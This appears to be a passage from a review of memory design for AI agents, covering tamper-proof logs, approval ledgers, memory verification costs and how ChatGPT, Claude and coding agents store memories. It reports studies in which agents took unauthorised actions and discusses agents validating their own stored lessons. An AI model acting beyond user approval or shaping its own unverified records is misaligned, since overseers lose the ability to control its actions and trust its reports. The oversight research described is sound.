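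The alternative is to give the agent memory and keep an independent log that it can read but not change. Each note would cite the log entries that support it, so a claim such as "duplicate of the new one" would need a recorded comparison. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes the danger of letting an agent judge its own work before it stores the lesson. It reports a proposal to divide these jobs among different models and save a lesson only when they agree.

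Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for separate records. They added a ledger that lists each proposal, who made it, whether the user accepted it and which words show this. Software checks the ledger against fixed rules before the agent takes an important action. With full conversation histories, the share of pairs that agents handled correctly rose from 6 to 56 percent for one model and from 13 to 49 percent for another. With one of the ordinary memory systems, unauthorised actions fell from 30 to 9 percent and from 44 to 8 percent.

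Some of this improvement came from the checks rather than the ledger. A comparison version of the system applied the same rules to the original conversations but kept no ledger. Adding the ledger helped one model significantly, but not the other. Even with the ledger, agents failed about half of the pairs.

Checking also has drawbacks. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared two ways of writing memories about simulated users. The more careful method preserved 84.5 percent of the facts, compared with 74.6 percent for the other, and made 4.0 errors per audit instead of 8.5, but it processed about 4.6 times as much text. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that stricter checks can reject valid memories as well as distorted ones, which may leave an agent without information it needs later.

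The two positions are closer than they seem, because the overseer and the agent do not need the same memory. An operator can keep a full log of every session and still have the agent start each one without notes. The log preserves most of the benefits for oversight, including the ability to compare reports and trace actions. The agent itself needs memory only when it has to continue earlier work or keep a commitment. In those cases, a few notes that cite their sources are safer than a large collection of the agent's own conclusions. The case for any memory is much weaker for an agent that answers unrelated questions.

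### What current products do

Most products are no longer strictly memoryless. According to Salle and colleagues, widely used coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor, mostly handle long sessions by summarising them. The project's files also survive between sessions, so these agents have a lasting record of their results, though not necessarily of how they reached them.

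Researchers tried saving an agent's complete history to a file before each summary and telling the agent where to find it. This did not improve performance on the tasks, and one older model did worse. An overseer could still use such a file to recover a rule missing from a summary.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all carry information between conversations. Dash and colleagues note that users can review, change and delete the saved memories. But users can usually do this only after an entry has been saved, because the system creates nearly all entries itself. Zaman and Hoque, who also searched for requests in several languages and allowed for misspellings, found that over 95 percent of entries were automatic.

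Both studies examined ChatGPT's older memory, which saved separate entries during a conversation. OpenAI's newer version, Dreaming, uses "a background process that allows ChatGPT to learn from many conversations". This may correct some mistakes, because the system can compare several conversations before saving an entry. It could also make a false memory harder to trace, since a user can't check an entry that combines ten conversations against a single message.
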